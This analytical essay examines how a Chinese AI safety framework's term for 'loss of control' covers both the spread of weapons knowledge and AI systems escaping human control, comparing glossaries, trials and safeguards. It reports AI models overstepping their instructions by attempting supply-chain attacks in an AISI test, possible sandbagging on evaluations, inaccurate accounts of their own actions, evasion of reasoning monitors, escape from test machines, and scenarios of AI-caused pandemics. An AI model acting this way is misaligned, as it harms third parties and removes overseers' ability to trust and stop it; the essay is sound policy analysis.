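Word for word, the title of the weapons entry reads "nuclear, biological, chemical, missile weapons knowledge, capability *shikong*", or, more loosely, "weapons knowledge and capabilities getting out of control". The official translator chose "loss of control over", which is accurate enough but turns a statement about knowledge into one about an unnamed person or body that used to control it. Geopolitechs avoids the problem by listing the same risk as "the spread of nuclear/biochemical weapon knowledge".

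The Tsinghua CISS glossary may explain how knowledge can go out of control even though it doesn't do anything. Its author, Li Qiang, a scholar of military law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains control partly as keeping a thing from going beyond its limits (使不超出范围). In this sense, knowledge is out of control when it has spread further than it should, as with an epidemic, rather than when it behaves wrongly, as with a car.

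Li finds two dimensions in *shikong*. The first is that a thing can no longer work according to set rules or human wishes, and the second is that people lose the ability to handle and manage it. For the second he needs a longer construction, 失去对…, "to lose … over", because *shikong* alone doesn't express the relation between people and the thing. He also notes that the "thing" in the first dimension may be a person or a machine, but the English version of his entry has only "a system", so Chinese readers get a wider idea of what can go out of control than English readers do.

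Because the text is bilingual, readers can check how much of the confusion comes from translation. Four of the phrases below are from Framework 2.0 as Tsinghua CISS reproduces it, and the one about behaviour is from a white paper on AI agents.

| Chinese | Word for word | English version |
|---|---|---|
| 核生化导武器知识、能力失控 | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missile weapons knowledge, capability *shikong* | "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of these weapons |
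| 行为失控 | Behaviour *shikong* | "Behavioral loss of control" |
| 失控风险 | *Shikong* risk | "uncontrolled risks" |
| 人工智能失控事件 | AI *shikong* incident | "incidents where AI loses control" |
| 脱离人类控制 | Break away from human control | "loss of human control" |

The last phrase comes from the title of the entry on AI systems and does not contain *shikong*. In the Chinese titles, AI breaks away from human control, while weapons knowledge goes out of control. The English translation uses "loss" for both, which removes this difference.

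The translation also renders a single Chinese word in several ways, one of which is misleading. "Incidents where AI loses control" sounds as if the AI had control and lost it, but the Chinese means incidents in which AI gets out of control. Framework 3.0's English table of contents is similarly inconsistent with another Chinese word, which it translates as "secondary" in the title on one class of risks and "derivative" in the title on the remedies for that class. Because the translation is so loose, the preposition "over" is weak evidence of what Beijing believes.

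Still, the Chinese text is ambiguous too, because *shikong* is a broad word. The principle on preventing *shikong* is about keeping AI under human control, and the framework's list of measures also mentions the risk of AI *shikong*. Someone who reads the whole document in Chinese will therefore find the same word used for both dangers, even though the titles of the two entries differ. The translation makes the two entries look more alike than they are.

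Chinese commentary sometimes links the two dangers by their scale. Sheehan and Singer quote an explainer by Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who welcomes Framework 2.0's attention to "existential risks". He gives two separate examples, people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI developing behaviour that nobody can control, and groups them because of how much harm either could do. Readers who sort risks by severity rather than cause will be less troubled that both are called "loss of control".

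### The American and Chinese glossaries

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua CISS have run an unofficial dialogue on AI in national security since 2019. Its participants decided to write parallel glossaries so that each side would know precisely what the other meant. Brookings (2024) published the first American list in August of that year and has extended it twice. The second extension, on 20 January 2026, added one term, probably "loss of control", since the Chinese entry for that phrase is dated 28 December 2025.

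The American entry defines loss of control as "A context in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". It lists possible causes such as misalignment, deception and self-replication, and does not mention weapons. The definition is still broad, because "or oversee" means that a company could lose control of an obedient agent if it could no longer see what the agent was doing.

Elsewhere in their glossary, the American experts also apply "out of control" to something other than an AI system. They define an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which can begin with a technical failure or with a government's intentional use of an AI-powered weapon. In the second case, the weapon may work perfectly while governments lose confidence that they can tell which actions will escalate the conflict. This is quite close to the Chinese pattern, but the meaning is clear because the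 phrase identifies the crisis as what is out of control.

Li notes in the Chinese entry that Chinese literature has no established definition of loss of control for AI. He proposes his own, guided by the framework's passage on AI escaping human control. Under his definition, an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate according to the goals humans intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee its operation and intervene. The deleted database meets the first condition. The two glossaries largely agree up to this point.

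They differ in what Li lists under his definition. One item is "behavioral loss of control", in which an AI agent leaves its intended course, for example because its objective doesn't match what people wanted. The other is the weapons entry from Framework 2.0, which he reproduces in full.

It isn't clear that the weapons entry belongs there. The chatbot that correctly told a man how to culture a dangerous pathogen did what its user intended, and its operator could still switch it off. Li's definition refers to the goals of *renlei* (人类), humankind, and humankind never intended chatbots to train terrorists. If that is enough to make this case a loss of control, the term covers every misuse of AI, including a fraudster's use of a chatbot to write his letters. A simpler explanation for the entry is that Li was collecting examples of how official documents use *shikong*, as a glossary author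 should, and this was one of them.

Most of Li's entry makes sense only for AI systems. He borrows two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" requires the state to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as support it with money, training or equipment. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the acts in question. Li suggests that lawyers could apply both tests to AI systems by analogy. The analogy works because an AI system, like an armed group, can carry out orders or disobey them, which a body of knowledge cannot do.

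The list of measures also mentions weapons. Under a heading about building consensus on the risk of AI *shikong*, Li reproduces a recommendation from Framework 2.0 to tighten controls on the end use of AI, with requirements for its use in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile settings. The stated purpose is to prevent misuse. Version 1.0 had a similar sentence about end use, but that sentence appeared under a heading about grading AI systems and didn't mention weapons or loss of control.

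End-use controls restrict what people may do with a working AI system, so they are an odd remedy for one that people can no longer control. They make sense if "AI *shikong*" includes the spread of weapons knowledge through AI. The drafters may also have gathered several sensible measures under one heading without sorting them by risk. The last recommendation under the heading supports that more modest explanation, because it calls for developers to test regularly whether a model might pose a risk of *technical* loss of control (技术失控). Whoever added "technical" may have felt that *shikong* alone was too vague. The English version omits the adjective.

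### Other words that Chinese authors use

Chinese has other words for the weapons danger besides *shikong*. Scholars at Tsinghua use both *lanyong* (滥用, misuse) and *kuosan* (扩散, spread or proliferation) when they write about terrorists and AI. In March 2026 the centre published a collection on this subject by Lu Chuanying (鲁), Xiao Qian (肖) and colleagues (2026), *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("The misuse of AI by non-state actors and its effects on international security").

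Lu writes that AI could help such groups to develop, transport and deploy weapons cheaply and secretly, which would amount to arms proliferation. Within three months, while at the same centre, Li Qiang wrote the glossary entry on *shikong* (loss of control) and contributed a chapter with *lanyong* (misuse) in its title. This would be hard to explain if Chinese experts lacked the concept of misuse or always thought of it as a loss of control.

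Xiao comes closest to saying what the two ideas have in common. In a discussion of open and closed models, she argues that the risk comes from the fast and uncontrolled spread of certain high-risk capabilities, not from openness itself. "Uncontrolled spread" would explain the weapons entry in Framework 2.0 well, since it means that the knowledge spreads and nobody is holding it back.

Officials also use both sets of terms. Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, answering a reporter's question about AI and biological weapons, mentioned safeguards against *shikong* and, separately, the prevention of misuse. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) translates his *shikong* as "getting out of control". Like the Chinese, the English phrase doesn't imply that anyone in particular had control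 before.

### Older uses in nuclear and defence work

The phrase in the weapons entry may seem less strange to English speakers who work with dangerous materials than to AI researchers. Stix and colleagues collected examples from other industries, including a missing radioactive source, information obtained by strangers and a nuclear weapon seized by an adversary. In each case, someone responsible for keeping something away from others failed to do so.

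Of these, compromised information is the closest match for weapons knowledge. When a radioactive source disappears, an inspector can notice that it is missing, and the police may recover it. When someone copies information, the owner still has the original. The owner may not find out for years, and cannot recover the copy in any useful sense. The weapons entry describes this kind of loss, except that the knowledge was already partly public and an AI system has made it easier to find and put together.

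"Control" has a related meaning throughout arms policy. An export control is a rule about who may receive an item, not about how the item behaves. Someone from that field who reads that AI could make "existing control systems ineffective" will think of licences and inspections, while an AI engineer may think of an off switch. TC260's framework describes a failure of controls in the arms-policy sense. Its wording need not have come from nuclear regulators, since Chinese and English both already had a word for such a failure.

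The older uses of "loss of control" cause little confusion because people in each industry know what they are supposed to keep under control. At a radiation clinic, for example, the phrase refers to a radioactive source. In AI policy, it could refer to the AI system or to the knowledge the system contains, so the phrase needs to specify which. The full title of the weapons entry does this, but a shortened reference to "loss of control" does not.

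## How do the two risks differ in cause, evidence and remedy?

The shared name matters more because the two risks mostly arise in different ways and require different safeguards from developers, although a few safeguards help with both. Researchers also look for different evidence of each risk.

### What has to go wrong

For a chatbot to make a biological attack possible, a user who asks it how to culture a dangerous pathogen must intend harm, which most people who ask about pathogens don't. The chatbot must give the user real uplift, and its safeguards must be either absent or bypassed. The user also needs materials, equipment and enough practical skill to turn written instructions into a weapon. If only the uplift is missing, the user may still carry out an attack, but AI will not have made it possible.

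The agent that disables monitoring software while tidying a company's servers can cause harm without anyone intending it. For this to happen, the agent must act against its instructions, be capable enough to do harm and have the access to do it, such as passwords, a network connection or permission to delete files. The people responsible must also fail to stop it in time, because they don't notice, can't reach the controls or react too slowly. An agent that ignores instructions but can only write text into an empty folder can do little harm because it lacks access to anything important.

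The two risks also differ in the number of opportunities for harm. Few people want to build a weapon of mass destruction, so the danger from weapons knowledge depends heavily on how many do and how much AI improves their chances. An AI agent, however, can go wrong on any ordinary task. If an agent exceeded its authority once in 100,000 tasks and customers gave it a million tasks a day, it would do so ten times a day. Even such a low failure rate can be a serious problem, because only one of those cases would need to involve dangerous access.

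The two risks also differ in how much time people have to intervene and who can do so. A chatbot may give someone weapons information months before he attacks. Once he has saved the answer, a supplier or the police might still stop him, but the AI company can't. When an AI agent exceeds its instructions, harm can follow within minutes, and the people running the agent are usually best placed to prevent it.

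### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to measure uplift in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked.

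For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks modelled on reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They produced a virus commonly used in gene therapy rather than a dangerous pathogen. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and an inventory that mixed the right materials with irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

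The main test was whether a participant could complete the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

That result is weak evidence that AI gives no help, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the sequence. With the actual low completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

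The individual tasks suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

They then combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true figure if the model's assumptions hold, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. If ten in a hundred novices would complete a task without AI, about 14 would complete it with AI under the central estimate, and about seven or 26 at the ends of the interval. AI might therefore have slightly hindered novices, although the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after the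 trial, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one.

The trial also gives some idea why the models did not help more. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and novices may not know enough to spot such mistakes. Participants who used AI more did no better in cell culture than those who used it less. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video shows what a healthy cell culture looks like and how to handle it. The weapons entry in Framework 2.0 moves from knowledge to ability within a single clause, but there was a large gap between the two for most participants in this trial.

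Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a terrorist. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and all the materials, and the models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to screen out dangerous requests and answers. Other features may have made AI look less useful than it could be. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models and were not allowed to study outside the sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The trial included no experienced biologists, who could better judge and use a model's advice, and did not cover chemical or nuclear weapons or missiles.

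None of these figures measures the uplift from a 2026 model. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the later weeks. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to that generation, used by those novices on that kind of task. A newer model might make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and its users might be better at questioning it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. But a newer model's test scores aren't enough to infer a large uplift, since the 2025 models also did very well on written biology tests.

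Evidence on the newer models is less direct. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and rated its biological and chemical capabilities "High", one level below "Critical". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, summarises conflicting outside assessments from OpenAI's system card. Sequitur Research found large improvements over the previous model, SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats.

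The disagreement may come from differences between the tests, but thezvi's best guess is that the model recognised it was being evaluated and did worse than it could have, which researchers call sandbagging. If he is right, uplift will become harder to measure as models become less candid, because evaluators will need some assurance about a model's behaviour before they can trust its score on weapons knowledge.

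### How often do AI agents exceed their instructions?

Researchers studying loss of control over AI need to see what a system does when nobody has asked it to do harm. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) report such a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. They designed the test after several real incidents, including one in which AISI's own test agents acted against real people and organisations.

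The researchers gave each model a simulated hacking challenge. The instructions listed the parts of a network that the model could attack. The public internet wasn't on the list, but access to it seemed to have been left on by accident, which gave the model an apparent way around the challenge. Most runs began with a summary of earlier work, like those that agents write when they run out of room for their full records. In one published example, the summary describes more than 19 hours of failed attempts to break into a device that accepts only digitally signed software.

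In a typical serious case, GPT-6 Astra decided to attack the supply chain by putting malicious code into software that the target relied on. It picked an open-source project, looked up the person who maintained it and wrote the code. It then tried to create a false identity on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and asked the maintainer to accept a misleading description of the change. The earlier summary had not suggested any of this. Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the project and its maintainer by inventing the response to every command.

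GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6%. GPT-5.5, which Souly and colleagues tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Their counts include attempts that the simulated maintainer blocked, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the same figures (29.2% and 6.3%) as completed attacks.

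Part of the behaviour seems to come from loosely worded instructions. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most violations in early testing, GPT-6 Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, Astra still attacked in 4 of 49 runs.

In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. Each time it received the same automatic reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes even after noting in its written reasoning that the message was probably automatic. Asking is useful, and the two older models never did it, but it does not give people control if nobody reads the requests.

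The 29% figure comes from scenarios that Souly and colleagues wrote to provoke misbehaviour, so it does not estimate how often GPT-6 Astra misbehaves in ordinary use. They also turned off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block harmful cyber activity, and they think these would have stopped much of what they saw. But some runs ended while the model was still struggling to open a false account, so longer runs might have produced a higher figure.

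A harder problem is that the model may have known that the targets weren't real. GPT-6 Astra often looked for signs of a simulation, found genuine mistakes and sometimes cited them to justify an attack. It also saw mistakes that weren't there. For example, it miscounted the characters in a 64-character code and concluded that the code was fake. Souly and colleagues can't say how far these suspicions caused the attacks. They point out that the model sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real, and that it broke its instructions either way. This supports the claim that the model disobeyed, but it doesn't establish how often it would attack a real maintainer.

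OpenAI's own tests produced the opposite ranking. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* ("OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra") reports that the company recreated the circumstances of a real breach and ran both models without their usual safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI concludes that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope.

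Both results can be correct. OpenAI strengthened its alignment training after that breach, so the newer model may have learned to avoid one known failure without learning to avoid similar ones. It may also have recognised one test as a simulation more readily than the other. AISI's hundred varied scenarios seem a better guide to behaviour in new situations than a reconstruction of one incident, but they cover only one type of misconduct.

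AISI's findings have changed quickly. In December 2025 it reported early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in any model it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The simulated attacks came nine months later. The two reports don't establish a trend, because the tests were different and AISI designed the later one to look for behaviour that had since appeared in real incidents.

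### Capability adds to both risks

Tests of raw skill don't fit neatly under either risk. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had made hard to break into. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

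The models were following AISI's instructions to break in, so this was not a loss of control. But it shows what an agent could do if it turned the same skill on a target nobody had chosen. A criminal might also be able to use that skill if the safeguards failed, although AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network.

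A more capable model can raise both risks at once. Its test score alone doesn't show which risk is more likely to cause harm, because that depends on who can use the model, how well it follows instructions and what it can access.

### Developers' separate verdicts

Developers have to judge the two risks separately, and can reach different verdicts. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as the first model it would release at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes that level as the ability to find new vulnerabilities and attack secure systems without human help. OpenAI released the model in September 2026 but restricted access to its strongest cyber features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Framework 2.0's entry does not include cyberattacks among its weapons, but this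 restriction, like limits on weapons knowledge, keeps a dangerous ability away from people who might abuse it.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, mainly because of its behaviour. In internal tests it sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

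OpenAI needed both verdicts because neither remedy would have solved the other model's problem. GPT-6.1 Astra could have given even an honest accountant a false report of its work, so restricting it to trustworthy customers would not have been enough. OpenAI would still have needed to restrict GPT-6 Astra's cyber features if the model had been perfectly obedient, because criminals could give it orders too.

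OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. In the system card passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI again grades the model's dangerous capabilities separately from its behaviour. The model kept the "Critical" grade in cybersecurity and reached "High" for its ability to improve AI systems. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

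Anthropic makes a similar division. Its May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment as separate areas of assessment. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying alignment properties.

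Anthropic needed both of those findings. A model no more capable than one already on sale probably gives a malicious user little that is new. But it can still be less reliable than the earlier model, so comparing their abilities could not establish that Opus 5 would follow instructions. The conclusion also depends on the earlier judgement of Fable 5, and any mistake in that judgement would carry over.

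### Which safeguards work against which risk?

The seven safeguards below are in common use or under discussion. Several of them help with only one of the two risks.

| Safeguard | Against the spread of weapons knowledge | Against loss of control over AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering weapons data out of training | Strong: the model has less to pass on | Little: an agent can disobey without knowing any weapons science | Further training may restore the knowledge |
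| Refusals | Strong: the model declines dangerous requests | Partial: the model may also decline to take a harmful step itself | Users find ways round them |
| User vetting | Strong: fewer malicious people get access | Little: an honest user's agent can still disobey | Vetted users can lie or lose their passwords |
| Securing the weights | Strong: thieves can't copy the model and strip its safeguards | Strong: the model can't easily run where nobody can stop it | No use once a developer publishes the weights |
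| Limiting permissions | Partial: advice needs no permissions, but ordering materials does | Strong: a disobedient agent can reach less | Mistakes in setting the limits |
| Monitoring | Strong: staff can spot suspicious requests | Strong: staff can spot unauthorised actions | Late alerts, and models that evade the monitor |
| Shutdown | Partial: it ends further help but recalls nothing | Strong, if people act in time | Useless after the harm is done |

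Filtering training data is the safeguard most specific to weapons knowledge. Framework 2.0 recommends it, and AISI tested it on open-weight protein models. AISI found that filtering was effective and selective but might not survive fine-tuning, in which someone trains a finished model further on their own data. This matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't vet users, monitor them or shut the model down. Filtering at least forces a malicious user to find the missing data and do the extra training.

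Models' refusals have become harder to get around, but they still fail. AISI's testers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safety rules on many subjects. By December 2025 they needed several hours. Computer Weekly reports that they still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Two months later AISI described an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Progress can also reverse, as when OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra resisted jailbreaks less well than before and had to adjust how the model refused high-risk requests.

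Vetting lets a developer give some users help that it refuses to most people. OpenAI planned to offer a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small group that it approves separately. Each approval covers a particular field and use, and monitoring continues. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. These measures depend on the user's identity or record, which matters much less when the user is honest and the agent is at fault.

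Securing a model's weights protects against both risks, for different reasons. A terrorist group with a stolen copy could remove the model's refusals and use it unmonitored. If a model copied itself to outside computers, its developer could not shut that copy down. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra considers the second possibility and warns that research agents may have opportunities to obtain passwords or model weights.

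Limits on permissions work mainly against disobedient agents. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems after an agent got onto the internet during training in September 2026, and resumed only after cutting off the systems' internet access. Such limits can fail if they are set up wrongly. In the Zero Energy test, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking through the outer defences. Permissions would matter more for weapons if AI systems could place orders or run laboratory equipment, since they might then supply some of the practical skill that the novices in Boston lacked.

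Monitoring comes closest to a shared remedy, but staff have to look for different things for each risk. They detect misuse by examining what the user wants, and the model's compliance may be the warning sign. They detect an agent that is exceeding its instructions by comparing its actions with those instructions, since the user's requests may all be innocent. A monitor that looks only for dangerous subjects could miss an agent that deletes a database without permission.

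The remedy for losing control of an AI system also has to work quickly. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert 15 minutes after the September agent's breach, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint. Some monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading these monitors in some tests. A human criminal can also try to fool a monitor but usually can't rewrite the model's reasoning.

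### Where the remedies conflict

The remedies for the two risks conflict most clearly over obedience. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it easier for the developer to control, but can also make it more willing to follow a malicious user's instructions. Developers usually address this by training the model to put their rules above users' requests. When the model refuses a user's request for help with a pathogen, it disobeys the user but stays under the developer's control, so "control" has a clear meaning here only if one specifies who has it.

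Even when the orders are ranked, the model still has to decide which requests break the rules. If it refuses too readily, it will obstruct a doctor or a security engineer with a good reason to ask, but some users will deceive it if it gives them the benefit of the doubt. A model with more freedom to judge its users' motives might catch more of the deceptive ones, but it would also be harder to predict.

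There is a similar trade-off between persistence and restraint. Mint reports that with GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI made progress against "model laziness", in which a model tries less hard when a task becomes difficult. But the company had to weigh greater persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when its first idea fails. That persistence can be dangerous, as in the simulated attacks, where GPT-6 Astra turned to the open-source project after a long series of failures.

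Testing for misuse can itself cause a loss of control. To find out what a model could help a criminal do, evaluators often switch off its refusals and filters, which also removes protection against the model's own unauthorised actions. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test in July 2026 while OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and that OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the breach. OpenAI has since isolated its test environments better and added monitoring, according to Fortune (2026). Souly and colleagues went further and simulated everything their models could interact with. This kept real people safe, but the researchers were unsure whether the models had believed the targets were real.

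## Which cases fit both meanings, or neither?

The chatbot that explains how to culture a pathogen and the agent that disables its monitoring software are easy to classify, because each involves only one kind of loss of control. Real incidents, and the scenarios that worry researchers, are often harder to classify. It helps to ask whether a person intended the harm, whether the system acted outside its instructions, and whether those responsible could still stop it.

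If the man with the pathogen question intends harm, his answers are yes, no and yes. For the agent tidying the servers, they are no, yes and no. The answers to the second and third questions together show whether people have lost control of an AI system. None of the three answers shows whether weapons knowledge has spread, which requires checking who has learned what.

Which cases fit both meanings, or neither, depends on whose instructions and whose control count. Here, the instructions are those of whoever is running the system at the time, and that person or company is also responsible for stopping it. If someone else developed the system, the developer's position can be quite different.

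### Stolen and released models

When a thief copies a model's weights, the developer permanently loses control of that copy and can't update it, monitor its use or switch it off. But the thief, who presumably has some harm in mind, can do all of these things, and the model follows his instructions.

Theft is therefore not a loss of control over AI as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it, because the thief controls the model and the definition requires that no one does. The EU Code of Practice is less clear, since it refers to "humans" losing the ability to direct a model without specifying which humans. The more natural reading seems to be people in general, which would exclude a model under a thief's command, and the Code already covers stolen weights as a cybersecurity breach. If the model had copied itself to the outside computer and begun to run there on its own, the second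 and third answers would change, and so would the result.

A theft can also lead to a loss of control over weapons knowledge, but only if the model gives real uplift.

Open release has much the same result as theft, except that the developer gives up control on purpose and anyone who downloads the model gains it. This helped Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after an attack on its systems in July 2026. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, the company first tried commercial models, but they were no help in examining records of the attack because the details set off their safeguards. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines.

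Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, concluded that companies in sensitive fields need models they can "control independently". He sees open weights as increasing control because he means the user's control, not the developer's. Z.ai could not have stopped Hugging Face from using the model, and it could not stop a terrorist from using it.

A developer can also copy what a model can do without taking its weights. In July 2026 a White House adviser accused Moonshot, another Chinese developer, of a "large scale" effort to steal the capabilities of leading American models, according to a BBC article that appears in KBC's *Firm hacked by rogue OpenAI models*. If the accusation is true, the American companies still have full control of their own models but are no longer the only ones with those capabilities. That would be proliferation if the capabilities included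 making weapons, and a commercial loss otherwise.

### An agent launched to escape

Suppose an extremist downloads an open-weight model and orders it to copy itself across the internet, earn money to rent more computers and ignore all later commands, including his own. He intends harm, and the agent is following his original orders, but an hour later nobody can stop it.

This is both misuse and a loss of control over AI, a combination that Bengio and colleagues recognise. If the extremist had also trained the agent to give weapons instructions to anyone who asked, and those instructions gave real uplift, the case would fit both meanings of "loss of control".

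Definitions based on obedience or intention fit this agent less well. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition includes systems that act contrary to their instructions, but this agent does so only once somebody orders it to stop. It would still meet the definition, because another part covers systems that subvert a shutdown mechanism.

A second American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario". Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed it in July 2026. According to a news report on the website of Lieu's office, in such a scenario a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend. The extremist's agent would qualify, because the developer of the downloaded model did not intend the agent's actions. If a developer deliberately launched the same agent, the danger would be just as great,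 but the definition would apparently not cover it.

That description could also cover the chatbot that answers the question about pathogens, if giving a dangerous answer counts as a risky action. Its developer presumably didn't intend it to help with a biological attack. On this reading, an American bill would come close to the Chinese usage without mentioning weapons knowledge.

The nearest real event happened in a test, when an Anthropic researcher urged an early version of the company's Mythos model to escape from an isolated computer and send a message, according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. The model did so, then went beyond the order by gaining broad access to the internet. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a Claude model that escaped on a simulated user's orders, apparently in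 the same episode, and adds that it did not go on to hack anyone else.

Retellings can easily omit the instruction to escape. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article, mentions that the researcher received the model's email while having lunch in a park, but not that anyone had asked the model to escape. Without that detail, the test sounds like a spontaneous breakout, although the model was partly following instructions.

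### A pandemic that an AI system causes

Two of the 12 concrete scenarios in the review by Stix and colleagues end in an engineered pandemic. In one, by Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, an AI system takes over the data centre where it is being trained, fakes its test results, escapes and copies itself around the world. It then contacts terrorist groups and "manipulates and assists them" in making biological weapons. In the other, from a 2025 paper on superintelligent agents by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, the AI system secretly prepares the attack and releases a lethal virus itself. It might release more while people are still developing a vaccine.

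Both scenarios are losses of control over AI. Barnett and Gillen's scenario is also a loss of control over weapons knowledge, because terrorists become able to make weapons they couldn't make before. It also complicates the question about intention, because the terrorists mean to do harm but the AI system has manipulated them into it. Police who arrested them might find conversations that looked like ordinary misuse, and would have to notice that the AI system had approached the terrorists first.

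Framework 2.0's entry is about extremists and terrorists gaining knowledge of weapons, so it doesn't support reading Bengio's scenario as another case that fits both meanings. One could still argue for that reading, because an AI system that nobody authorised now has the capacity to make a weapon. Training a model without material on weapons is a remedy for both risks here, since it would probably make the model less able to engineer a virus.

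Biological weapons also appear in a third scenario, in which an AI system uses them to kill almost everyone. Stix and colleagues classify this as human extinction because they group scenarios by their final outcome. That grouping suits a review of how bad a loss of control could be, but it can't be used to identify which risk caused a real outbreak. A terrorist with an obedient chatbot might release the same virus and cause the same illness. To tell the cases apart, investigators would have to find out who decided to release the virus and whether any AI system involved was following orders.

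### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be a spying operation. It made the operation public that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to automate 80–90% of the work of breaking in.

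Although so much of the work was automated, the humans kept control in the sense that they decided what it was for. eSecurity Planet's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* explains that human operators set the broad goals, and the AI system divided them into tasks and carried these out. Anthropic's longer report describes autonomous operations "with human supervision" and calls this kind of activity "abuse of AI systems". IAPS agrees that people were directing and overseeing Claude. Similarly, an employer who delegates nine-tenths of a job still controls it if the employee does what he wants and stops when told to.

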